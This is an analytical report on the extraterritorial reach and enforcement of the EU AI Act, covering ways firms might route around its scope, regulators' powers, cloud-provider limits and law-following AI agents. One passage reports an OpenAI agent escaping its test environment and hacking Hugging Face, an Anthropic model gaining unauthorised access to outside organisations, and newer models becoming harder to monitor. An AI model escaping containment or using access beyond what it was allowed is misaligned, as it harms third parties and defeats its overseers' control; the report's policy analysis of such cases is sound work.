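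One version of this argument fails because the definition of an AI system in the European Commission's *Article 3* lists "recommendations" among a system's outputs. A system therefore does not fall outside the Act merely because a person makes the final decision. Okoro and Radeljić also conclude that human review does not necessarily take a case out of scope, because output may still be used when it informs or supports a decision. But this does not settle whether the bank used the recommendation in Singapore or Milan. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the recital aims to prevent circumvention, but point out that a court might still doubt whether an AI system had produced the decision that reached Europe.

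The outcome should depend on how much the analyst does. If she approves hundreds of scores a day without opening a file, she is only passing on the AI's output, and a court concerned about circumvention would probably treat her decisions as the AI's. If she interviews customers and often overrules the score, the bank has a better case. Under Bartylla's test, her location would matter little, because the Act would apply whenever EU banking or privacy law covered the loan.

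A human reviewer can also help a company that is plainly within the Act's scope. According to an article on Mondaq, a use on the high-risk list may not count as high-risk if the AI only assists a person and does not materially influence the decision. The analyst who follows nearly every score would not help the bank meet that condition.

A conventional program can take the place of the human. In an example from Yew and colleagues, AI models abroad tag the speech, sounds and images in a video, and a rule-based program combines the tags into one label. Only the label goes to Europe, where it improves video searches. The Act covers only systems that meet its definition of an AI system, as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) emphasise, and a recital excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Yew and colleagues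 recall that when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to develop crops with similar qualities that did not count as genetically modified.

This argument is probably weaker than the one about the human. A "machine-based system" can have many parts, so a regulator could treat the models and the rule-based program as a single AI system whose output is the label. Some programs that reason from expert-written rules and facts also count as AI. The company would have a stronger case if the AI had finished its work long before, for instance by writing entries for a database that an unrelated firm later searched by keyword.

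### Moving the servers

Moving servers abroad does not by itself help a deployer established in the Union avoid the Act. Yew and colleagues list it as a possible strategy, noting that clause (b) applies to deployers with their place of establishment in the Union. But a recruitment agency in Amsterdam that ranks job applicants with AI is still established in the Union if it rents machines in Singapore, so clause (b) still applies to it.

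| What the agency changes | Result |
|---|---|
| It rents servers in Singapore | Clause (b) still applies |
| It sets up a Singapore company to run the system, but managers in Amsterdam decide how to use it | Clause (b) probably still applies, because the managers in Amsterdam keep authority over the system |
| The Singapore company takes over those decisions and sends its rankings to Amsterdam | Clause (c) applies to the Singapore company |
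| Staff in Singapore study the rankings and send Amsterdam only the names of people to interview | Open to dispute |
| The Singapore company takes those decisions and serves only employers and applicants outside the Union | The Act probably does not apply |

To be reasonably sure of escaping the Act, the agency has to give up both its control of the system and its European business. This makes the Act harder to avoid than American regulators' first rules on overseas swaps, which banks could escape by deleting a guarantee from a contract.

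Server location may matter more for training a model. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues note that it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, cites a recital under which providers must comply wherever they train their models. But a recital cannot extend copyright law to acts that the law does not cover.

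### Hiring through a system abroad

Suppose an employer in Madrid rents a hiring system from a company in India. If staff in Madrid log in and screen the applicants themselves, the employer is a deployer under clause (b), and the Indian company has marketed its system in the Union under clause (a).

The employer might instead pay the Indian company to do the screening and send back a shortlist. The Indian company is then using its own system, and clause (c) applies because the employer uses the shortlist in Madrid. This is very close to the example in recital 22. Under Bartylla's test for such outsourcing, the output is used in the Union if supplying the system instead of the results would have counted as marketing it there. The employer may also remain a deployer if it keeps control over how the contractor uses the system.

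The Act therefore covers both arrangements, although the high-risk duties for hiring will not apply to either until December 2027.

In another case, a multinational group's affiliate in Singapore screens job applicants for a sister company in Lyon with a system it built. Nobody has marketed the system in the Union and the deployer is in Singapore, so only clause (c) can apply. If the affiliate sends its ranking to managers in Lyon, they use the output in the Union. If it chooses the new employee itself and gives the managers only the name, it can try to argue that a human abroad used the output. Bartylla would probably still apply the Act, because EU anti-discrimination law covers a job in Lyon. In *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Yusifli (2024) likewise concludes that foreign employers must comply when they use high-risk systems to monitor and evaluate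 workers in the EU.

The result could differ for someone who lives in Lyon and applies to the affiliate for a job in Singapore. The applicant is in the Union, but the affiliate uses the ranking to fill a post in Singapore, so on an ordinary reading clause (c) does not apply.

### Influencing voters outside the Union

Suppose a Dutch holding company owns a company in Dubai that uses AI to write misleading messages for voters in Ghana. None of the first three clauses applies on these facts alone, because nobody markets the system in the Union, the deployer is in Dubai, and the voters receive the messages in Ghana. The AI Act does not apply to a company just because its owner is Dutch. The American chip rule, by contrast, applies to a Chinese group's subsidiaries wherever they are.

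But if the managers in the Netherlands chose the AI system and direct its use, the holding company probably has authority over the system and is a deployer under clause (b). The holding company might then have broken the ban on manipulative AI, which applies when a system distorts people's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's summary does not limit the ban to victims in the Union. A Dutch regulator would have to prove who gave the orders, which would be difficult if the Dubai company had three employees and AI systems did the rest of its work.

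Clause (c) could also apply to reports sent back to the Netherlands. According to the article on Mondaq, a Chinese subsidiary of a European company could come within the Act if it uses local AI to produce reports that its parent then uses and that affect employees or customers in the EU. An AI-written analysis of Ghanaian voters would also be output, but it would affect nobody in Europe. The messages to the voters would still be outside clause (c).

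A European company may have no duties under the Act when it only exports the technology. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observed that the draft Act did not cover exports from the EU, and clause (a) of the final version is still limited to the Union market. The Irish firm in Nussbaum's election example, which licensed its algorithm to a company in Bermuda, would probably have no obligations under the Act for that deal. If it had put the same system on the European market, the Act would apply to it there. Ireland could still use its other laws against the firm.

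### Watching exiles in the Union

Suppose a foreign government uses AI to search social media for exiles living in Berlin and work out whom they are meeting. The definition of a deployer includes public authorities, so the government could in principle come under clause (c). But if its security service reads the results at home, they are not "used in the Union" in the ordinary sense, even though the exiles are in Germany. The GDPR's monitoring test would suit the case better, because it depends on where the people being watched are. Under the second step of Bartylla's test, the AI Act might then apply because the GDPR does.

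If the government sends the results to agents in Berlin, who use them to find and threaten the exiles, the output is clearly used in the Union. The government could claim the exclusion for systems used exclusively for national security. The text of that exclusion does not specify whose security it means, although the Commission's guidelines discuss it mainly in connection with the member states, and it would be odd for an EU law to accept a foreign government's description of exiles as a security threat. The exclusion for foreign authorities would not help the government, because it is not cooperating with Germany under an agreement.

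The government would also have immunity under international law. A private company that did the work for it commercially might lack immunity, as Clearview did, but it could still try to rely on the national security exclusion. Germany would probably do better to arrest the agents in Berlin under its own criminal law. Those arrests would not stop the analysts abroad, and threats against an exile's relatives in the home country would be beyond Germany's reach.

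### Does the Act protect people outside the Union?

The Act protects people outside the Union only incidentally. According to Recital 22, clause (c) is meant to protect people located in the Union, and clause (g) mentions only affected persons there. Yusifli therefore finds no provisions directly about AI systems that manage workers outside the Union.

But clause (b) applies regardless of where the affected people live. If an employer in Amsterdam screens applicants in Nairobi for jobs in Kenya, it is a deployer established in the Union, so it will have to follow the high-risk rules when they take effect. The applicants should benefit from safeguards such as human oversight. It is less certain whether they could enforce rights of their own. Under Article 85, "any natural or legal person" with reason to suspect an infringement can complain to a regulator, and under Article 86 "any affected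 person" can ask the deployer to explain certain decisions. Yusifli suggests that this wording might help workers outside the EU if their company has a presence there. Clause (g) is evidence against that reading of Article 86, since it refers only to affected persons in the Union.

People have much less protection when the deployer is also outside the Union. Okoro and Radeljić consider an African bank that buys an AI system from a European vendor and uses it only in Africa. The bank is a deployer in a third country and nobody uses the output in the Union, so clause (c) does not apply to it. The bank's customers may still benefit from the Act if the vendor sells the bank the same system it had to make safe for European customers. Yusifli compares such indirect effects to a bouncing ball, which loses force with each bounce. But the vendor could also build a version without the safeguards for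 foreign buyers, and the Act would probably not apply to that version as long as nobody marketed it or used its output in the Union.

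## Whether the EU can enforce the AI Act abroad

The AI Act can cover a company in Minsk or Dubai, but EU officials may inspect premises only inside the EU. To make a foreign operator comply, the EU has to threaten something the operator values, usually its European customers and revenue. Regulators also cannot enforce duties that have not yet taken effect, and the EU has postponed some of the Act's most demanding ones.

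### What applies in December 2026

The Act's duties start in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which also added two bans. The EU delayed the rules for high-risk AI because, it said, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The table combines the new dates with those in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview and in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

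| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, including those on manipulative AI and social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission could not yet enforce |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output as AI-generated |
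| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that have their own safety laws |

The delay also gives companies a way to avoid the high-risk rules for longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system in the Union before the rules take effect can keep selling that version without following them until it changes the design significantly. For example, a foreign company could sell one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling the same version after the rules take effect. The Act's bans would still apply, and few providers could rely on this exemption for long because most AI products change often.

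### The ban on undressing tools

A provider breaks the new ban if it markets a system, such as ClothOff, whose purpose is to make realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also breaks the ban if its system foreseeably and reproducibly makes such pictures and it has no adequate safeguards against them, which could be true of a general chatbot like Grok. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material.

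A recital adds that a tool designed for intimate pictures should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. The sites in San Francisco's complaint, which allegedly never checked for consent, would not meet this standard.

The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the regulators, but the operators had had more than four months' notice, and most had evidently not left the EU market voluntarily.

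National authorities will have to deal with most of these sites. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act, supervises general-purpose models, systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. It probably supervises Grok on X, but it does not supervise an undressing site that runs on someone else's open-weight model. National authorities were slow to organise. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for supervision.

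### What regulators can demand of a foreign company

A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before marketing a general-purpose model there, with an exception for some open-source models. The same requirement will apply to high-risk systems. The representative keeps documents for regulators and answers their questions. It must also stop representing a provider that it has reason to think is breaking the Act. This gives regulators a contact in Europe, but the Act does not require a representative merely because a system is banned, so the operator of an undressing site need not appoint one.

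The AI Office can ask companies for information and for access to their models. When it supervises an AI system, it can send a "simple request", which the company may decline, or issue a binding decision. A misleading answer to either can lead to a fine. If a company ignores a decision, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, that is nearly €14 million a day.

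Regulators can also order changes to an AI system or model, or remove it from the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". For a model that people use online, this would mean cutting off European customers, but a recall could not retrieve published weights.

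Fines depend on the offence and the size of the company:

- For banned practices, the ceiling is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.
- For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3%, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) gives the same ceiling for breaches of the transparency rules.

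The AI Act caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual sales. The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with €100 billion in sales could owe up to €7 billion. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. An undressing service with sales of €2 million a year could owe at most €140,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense. Member states can add their own penalties and prosecute the same conduct under criminal law, which may deter the owner more.

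If an operator does not respond, the authorities can try to block its website. The EU's general market surveillance law, which also applies to AI systems, lets them order internet companies to restrict access when nothing else will remove a serious risk.

### The first requests to foreign companies

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. On 24 August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

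Mätzler infers from the letters that the AI Office expected every recipient to have appointed a representative by then. His firm acts as a representative for foreign providers, so he has an interest in saying this, but the law does require most foreign providers to appoint one.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had to explain two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office asked for more information after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The requests show how the EU treats American companies that want to keep selling in Europe. The incidents themselves are not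 examples of an obedient AI following a criminal's orders, since neither company seems to have intended the attacks.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether it covers models that escape from testing. An agent that escapes a closed test environment does not clearly fall under the Act's exclusion for testing, which does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

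Accounts of how the EU found out also conflict. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. But in a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, Commission officials say that both companies informed them before the incidents became public.

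In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had apparently not fined either company or ordered a model off the market.

### What different operators have to lose

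These powers work very differently depending on how much an operator needs Europe.

| Measure | Large company with European income | Small company that can leave | Operator with no European assets or lawful customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to appoint a representative | Appoints one | May find it another reason to leave | Ignores it, if it applies at all |
| Request for information | Answers, since refusing risks penalties | May answer or just withdraw | May never receive it |
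| Order to withdraw | Would lose a valuable market | Has often withdrawn already | Can move to a new web address |
| Fine | Could be very large, though appeals may take years | Limited to a small share of turnover | Hard or impossible to collect |

Large companies have the strongest reasons to cooperate with regulators, whose harder problem is checking what these companies tell them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. Signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

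Small companies can often comply by leaving a country's market, as Itai Tech did in Britain and several other undressing services did in Australia. Leaving the EU market would achieve much of what the new EU ban requires of providers, but users elsewhere could still make fake nude images of Europeans.

The third column matters most for obedient AI. It includes people who sell AI tools to fraudsters and people who run such tools from another country. They have no licence to lose and no honest European customers to protect, and a fine would probably go unpaid, as Clearview's did.

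The Act also offers little protection against many of these people even when they are in Europe. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, examined the Act's coverage of nine kinds of malicious use and found it extensive for only one, state surveillance and oppression. Coverage was partial or indirect for disinformation, abusive fake content, fraud and cyberattacks. There was almost none for biological and chemical weapons, deliberately destructive AI agents, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power. The analysis predates the ban on undressing tools, so it understates the current coverage of abusive content.

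Much of this was deliberate. Fraud and cyberattacks were already crimes, and EU lawmakers saw no need for a separate ban on committing them with AI. They also left out personal, non-professional use, which regulators could not monitor without mass surveillance. The Elcano Royal Institute accepts these reasons but argues that AI makes such crimes easier and more rewarding, so the threat of prosecution becomes a weak deterrent.

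That may be right, but broader coverage would not help much against an operator abroad. If the EU banned FraudGPT, one of the institute's examples of an AI tool for scams, a fine that nobody could collect would be unlikely to deter a seller already willing to risk prison for fraud. The ban might still be useful, because it would give authorities a clearer basis for having other companies block the seller's website.

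### Do companies follow EU rules everywhere?

If companies apply EU rules to all their customers, the Act could protect people even in countries where the EU has no power. This is called the "Brussels effect". A company must follow EU rules to keep its European customers, and selling one version of a product worldwide may be cheaper than selling two. The term also covers governments that copy EU law. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, EU policymakers hoped for this kind of influence, and the Council of the EU said the Act might set "a global standard for AI regulation".

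Whether a company makes a separate version for the EU depends on which part of the product the rule affects. Training a leading model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a second one for Europe. If it tests a model for dangerous abilities or improves its security to satisfy the AI Office, customers elsewhere will probably benefit too. But a company can easily vary filters, labels and refusals by the user's location.

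EU law may not make AI less obedient worldwide. X restricted Grok's ability to undress people in images only where this was illegal, and Facebook moved most of its users out of the GDPR's reach. Both companies kept their European business without giving users elsewhere the same legal protection.

More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed an EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content, and some may use the same marks worldwide. Companies may have other reasons to mark their output, however, which weakens this as evidence for the Brussels effect. OpenAI, for instance, presents its marks as part of a wider safety programme.

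The Elcano Royal Institute reports that India looks to the AI Act for inspiration, while civil society groups in South Africa have warned against copying European digital rules uncritically. The institute doubts that many countries will copy the Act in its present form, because the Act relies on a large body of other EU law that they would also have to adopt.

A company can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2026 EU institutions were pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, while OpenAI agreed to give the Commission access to its own new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The article does not show that Anthropic withheld access because of EU rules. Regnier said the Commission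 would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

The EU's enforcement powers under the AI Act may not cover a model that its developer never markets in the Union. If so, withholding a model from European customers would also prevent European regulators from overseeing it. The model could still be used against people in Europe, and regulators there would know less about it.

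### American opposition

Most of the companies at the centre of these disputes are American, and their government does not share the EU's approach. In summer 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan to make American AI the global standard. It had also revoked President Biden's order on safe AI and tried to stop American states from passing their own rules.

The EU has so far failed to persuade Trump to support a global agreement on AI, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and the EU then renewed its effort. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss the subject but would take time.

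American opposition probably matters more for enforcement against large companies than against small operators. The AI Office can fine OpenAI or take its products off the European market without American permission. But it has to consider how the United States might retaliate, and Europe buys American chips. Information requests carry little political risk for the EU. A fine of several billion euros would be a much better test of whether it is prepared to use its powers.

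### Do strict rules drive AI companies away?

Companies often argue that strict rules will hold back European AI or send it elsewhere. CADE Project's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Meta made a version of this argument in 2025, when it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the rules stifle innovation. Within Europe, Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness prompted many similar criticisms. The Digital Omnibus, which was partly a response to these concerns, acknowledges that compliance was more burdensome than expected.

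The usual evidence is the gap in AI investment, but the AI Act can hardly explain most of it. Private investment in the United States was nearly $110 billion in 2024, more than five times the European figure. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks American firms have benefited from their government's light regulation. Investors may have anticipated the Act, but it entered into force only in August 2024, and its first bans did not apply until 2025. The United States also has bigger technology companies and more venture capital.

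Critics of the argument can also point out that the Act covers any model sold in Europe, so a developer that moves from Paris to San Francisco gains little. The Act gives a developer more reason to stop selling in Europe than to move its offices. Meta did not leave the European market when it refused to sign the code, and a company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies.

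The argument is stronger for companies that use AI. An employer in the Union will have to follow the high-risk rules even when it hires people elsewhere, while a competitor in Singapore hiring for the same jobs will not. This puts the employer in the Union at a disadvantage. There is still little evidence that companies have moved, and the main high-risk duties have not started. But Houston and colleagues found that banks move money towards laxer rules, so it would be surprising if strict AI rules had no such effect. The Elcano Royal Institute warns that assessments made in the current political climate are likely to be biased. The open letter to EU leaders argues, contrary to Meta, that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

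### Arbitrage or fragmentation

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe a contest in which governments and companies both act strategically. Governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote their national interests, and companies sometimes try to capture the rules for their own benefit. Both have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation when choosing how to regulate.

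If the EU bans a tool but freely admits foreign services, operators can move abroad and keep their European customers. Requiring every foreign service to follow EU rules reduces this arbitrage. But when other countries do the same with different rules, companies have to build several versions of their products or leave some markets, and customers lose useful services along with harmful ones.

Countries could reduce both risks by agreeing on common rules. Lancieri and colleagues expect some to try this in groups with shared interests, as financial regulators did when they accepted one another's rules on swaps. But they also expect high stakes and conflicting interests to make agreement difficult and push governments towards isolation. The EU is seeking cooperation through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The open letter also asks the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international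 Technology Stability Board for AI.

The trade-off between market fragmentation and protection applies mainly to companies that want European customers. Fraudsters and foreign election firms can often target Europeans by email or social media without offering a service in the EU. Against these harms, the EU could accept a fragmented market and still get very little protection.

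## Limits set by providers or built into the model

A company that supplies AI or computing power can turn away a customer in any country without proving jurisdiction or collecting a fine. It can therefore impose limits on customers whom regulators cannot reach, including foreign governments, though a customer who dislikes those limits can look for another supplier. Developers could also build AI agents that refuse illegal orders wherever they run, but someone would have to decide which country's law the agents follow.

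### Microsoft and the intercepted calls

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A later *Guardian* report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, says that up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings were held in a data centre in the Netherlands. Officers could play back and analyse the calls of an entire population.

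Unit 8200 does not seem to have gone abroad to avoid Israeli law. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites intelligence sources who said the unit lacked the infrastructure to handle so many calls. The case is therefore not arbitrage, but it tests a supplier's rules against a state agency that foreign regulators have little power over. Microsoft only had to apply its own terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

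Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. To protect the customer's privacy, the investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages rather than the stored files. They found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including on the use of Dutch storage and AI services. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

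According to the Irish Examiner, the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, more than a month before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the reporters. Berger notes that Israeli officials told local media the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability. The officials had an interest in playing down the damage, but Microsoft's decision does not appear to have ended the surveillance.

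Microsoft continued to work for the ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms the earlier findings and lists what the company still supplies, including software, cloud services and AI translation.

Microsoft also depended on outsiders to learn what was happening. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had information the company could not access without breaking its privacy commitments. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried that some staff at its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters. Several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were reservists. Microsoft has since promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles staff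 with foreign security clearances, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

### A contract that forbids the supplier to refuse

Amazon would have been an attractive destination for the recordings because it had reportedly agreed not to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 Amazon and Google signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, known as Project Nimbus. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished investigation based on leaked Finance Ministry documents, reports that the contract bars both companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that cut Israel off would face legal action and heavy penalties.

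According to a ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The customer's own law replaces most of the supplier's rules. The companies won the contract over Microsoft, reportedly in part because they accepted such terms.

Google declined to confirm which demands it had accepted and maintained that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Amazon said it did not discuss customers without their consent. The Finance Ministry would not disclose the terms but said both companies had "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's vital interests.

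A small firm that wanted to run an illegal campaign could not negotiate a contract like this. A government can, because it brings a large order that several suppliers want. O'Keefe and colleagues expect similar commercial pressure in the market for AI agents, because every legal limit makes an agent less useful to a customer who wants to break the law. A supplier that removes the limit can win that customer from one that keeps it.

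### Refusing customers because of who owns them

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, restricts access by ownership as well as location. It already refused to serve certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the refusal to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of such a country, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

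Anthropic decides whom to serve partly by the customer's parent company, so it will not serve a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore. The American rule on rented chips also depends on the parent company, but Anthropic adopted its test more than a year earlier, without a government order.

Longer chains of ownership are less clear. If the Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore firm that owns 60% of a Malaysian one, the Shanghai company's share of the Malaysian firm is only 36%. But it can outvote the other owners at each step, so the Malaysian firm probably falls under the wider wording about control. A company in which a Chinese investor holds 40% and has a private agreement to direct it might fall under that wording too, if Anthropic found out about the agreement.

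Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. The companies could also use Claude to improve competing models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Neither reason concerns what a particular customer orders the AI to do. The rule excludes a harmless Chinese-owned accounting firm in Singapore but not a French fraudster in Dubai, whom Anthropic would have to stop under its other rules.

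The rule also applies to only one company's products. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China and that the restrictions had encouraged Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop their own models. A customer whom Anthropic refuses can still get another model, though it may be somewhat weaker.

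### Making cloud companies check their customers

Governments could make such checks a legal duty for the companies that rent out computing power. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare cloud companies to banks and airlines, which already have to identify their customers, keep records and turn some people away. They propose four roles for cloud companies:

- securing AI systems against theft and attack
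- keeping records of who uses how much computing power
- verifying customers' identities and some facts about their work
- cutting off customers who break the rules

A cloud company could do much of this without reading a customer's files, because it already has billing details and basic data on how its hardware is working. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and to measure how much computing power the job takes. It does not show what data the customer is using or what the model is producing. A regulator could learn that a company in Bermuda had rented 2,000 chips for a month, but not whether it was writing advertisements or impersonating voters. Microsoft's investigators faced a similar limit, since they could see how much storage the ministry used but would not look at its contents.

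In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training very capable models. The order is no longer in force, and it would have missed most small operations anyway. So would the scheme that Heim and colleagues propose, which targets customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

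Extending the checks to people who only use AI models would be harder. *Beyond Training* notes that a company training a model is usually a large, identifiable customer with one long job, whereas a model in use receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on privacy. The study finds that commercial technology for fifteen of its twenty mechanisms is already in use, but rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI itself, as an intelligence agency with its own data centre would.

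The usual objection to these proposals is that customers will move their work to another cloud. Heim and colleagues accept this, writing that the scheme's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption". If the United States alone required checks, a customer could rent from a company with no American connection. An agreement among the countries with the largest data centres would leave fewer alternatives, particularly for a customer who needs thousands of chips, though one who needs eight could still find them almost anywhere.

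A reporting duty can also fail if the cloud company warns its customer. Courts often forbid a company to tell a customer that it has handed over data. The Wire reports that the Nimbus contract provided for warnings through coded payments, with the amount in shekels based on the telephone code of the country that demanded the data. A secret American order would lead to a payment of 1,000 shekels, because the US telephone code is 1, and an Italian order to a payment of 3,900. Some lawyers thought the arrangement might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit, which Yew and colleagues call avoision. Amazon said it had no process for getting round its confidentiality obligations, and Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Neither answered when asked whether it had ever used the payment code.

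### Agents that refuse illegal orders

A limit built into the AI would not depend on a cloud company detecting misuse. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders even when refusing harms the interests of the person giving the orders. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties directly on the agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical reply, compares this legal status with Spanish law on entities without legal personality and questions whether the design is technically feasible.

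Older proposals for law-abiding machines usually had programmers translate particular rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them. Their priority is that agents obey the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on compensating people for harm, and they don't insist on obedience to every law. They argue most strongly for requiring this of agents that do government work, since legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being sued afterwards. In such high-stakes settings, they want agents to pass a test before anyone may use them. They are less sure what to require of private companies.

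Most of the proposed ways to make AI agents follow the law depend on national law. A state could make people liable for developing, possessing, supplying or using an agent that does not follow the law, but it would have the usual trouble holding people abroad liable. Two of the other proposals might work better across borders.

One option is to let people cancel contracts that a lawbreaking agent tricked them into. Courts in the victim's country could apply this rule, though it would not recover money the victim had already sent abroad. Another option is to design AI chips that run only certified agents. These chips would keep this restriction in any country, but older chips would not have it. Whoever certified the agents would also have to decide which country's law the agents should follow.

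O'Keefe and colleagues say almost nothing about that choice. They illustrate the danger with two invented cases and, for simplicity, assume that everything in them falls under American jurisdiction. In one, an AI agent extorts cryptocurrency from a sixteen-year-old by threatening to send fake pornography of him to his family and classmates. The assumption matters little here because extortion is a crime nearly everywhere. It matters a great deal for political messages, gambling or embryo editing, because countries disagree about these and a controller has the most to gain by moving when laws differ. A follow-up by the same group and other researchers (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*) still calls law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

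### Whose law should the agent follow?

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) ask which jurisdiction's law an AI system should follow. They list several candidates, including the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is, and where the people it affects are, but they do not choose among them. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide.

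One example can show how each rule works. A political consultant tells an AI agent to write to 50,000 voters in a neighbouring country, posing as local residents who have turned against a candidate. The consultant's country and the neighbour both forbid this, but a third country, where the consultant has rented servers, allows it.

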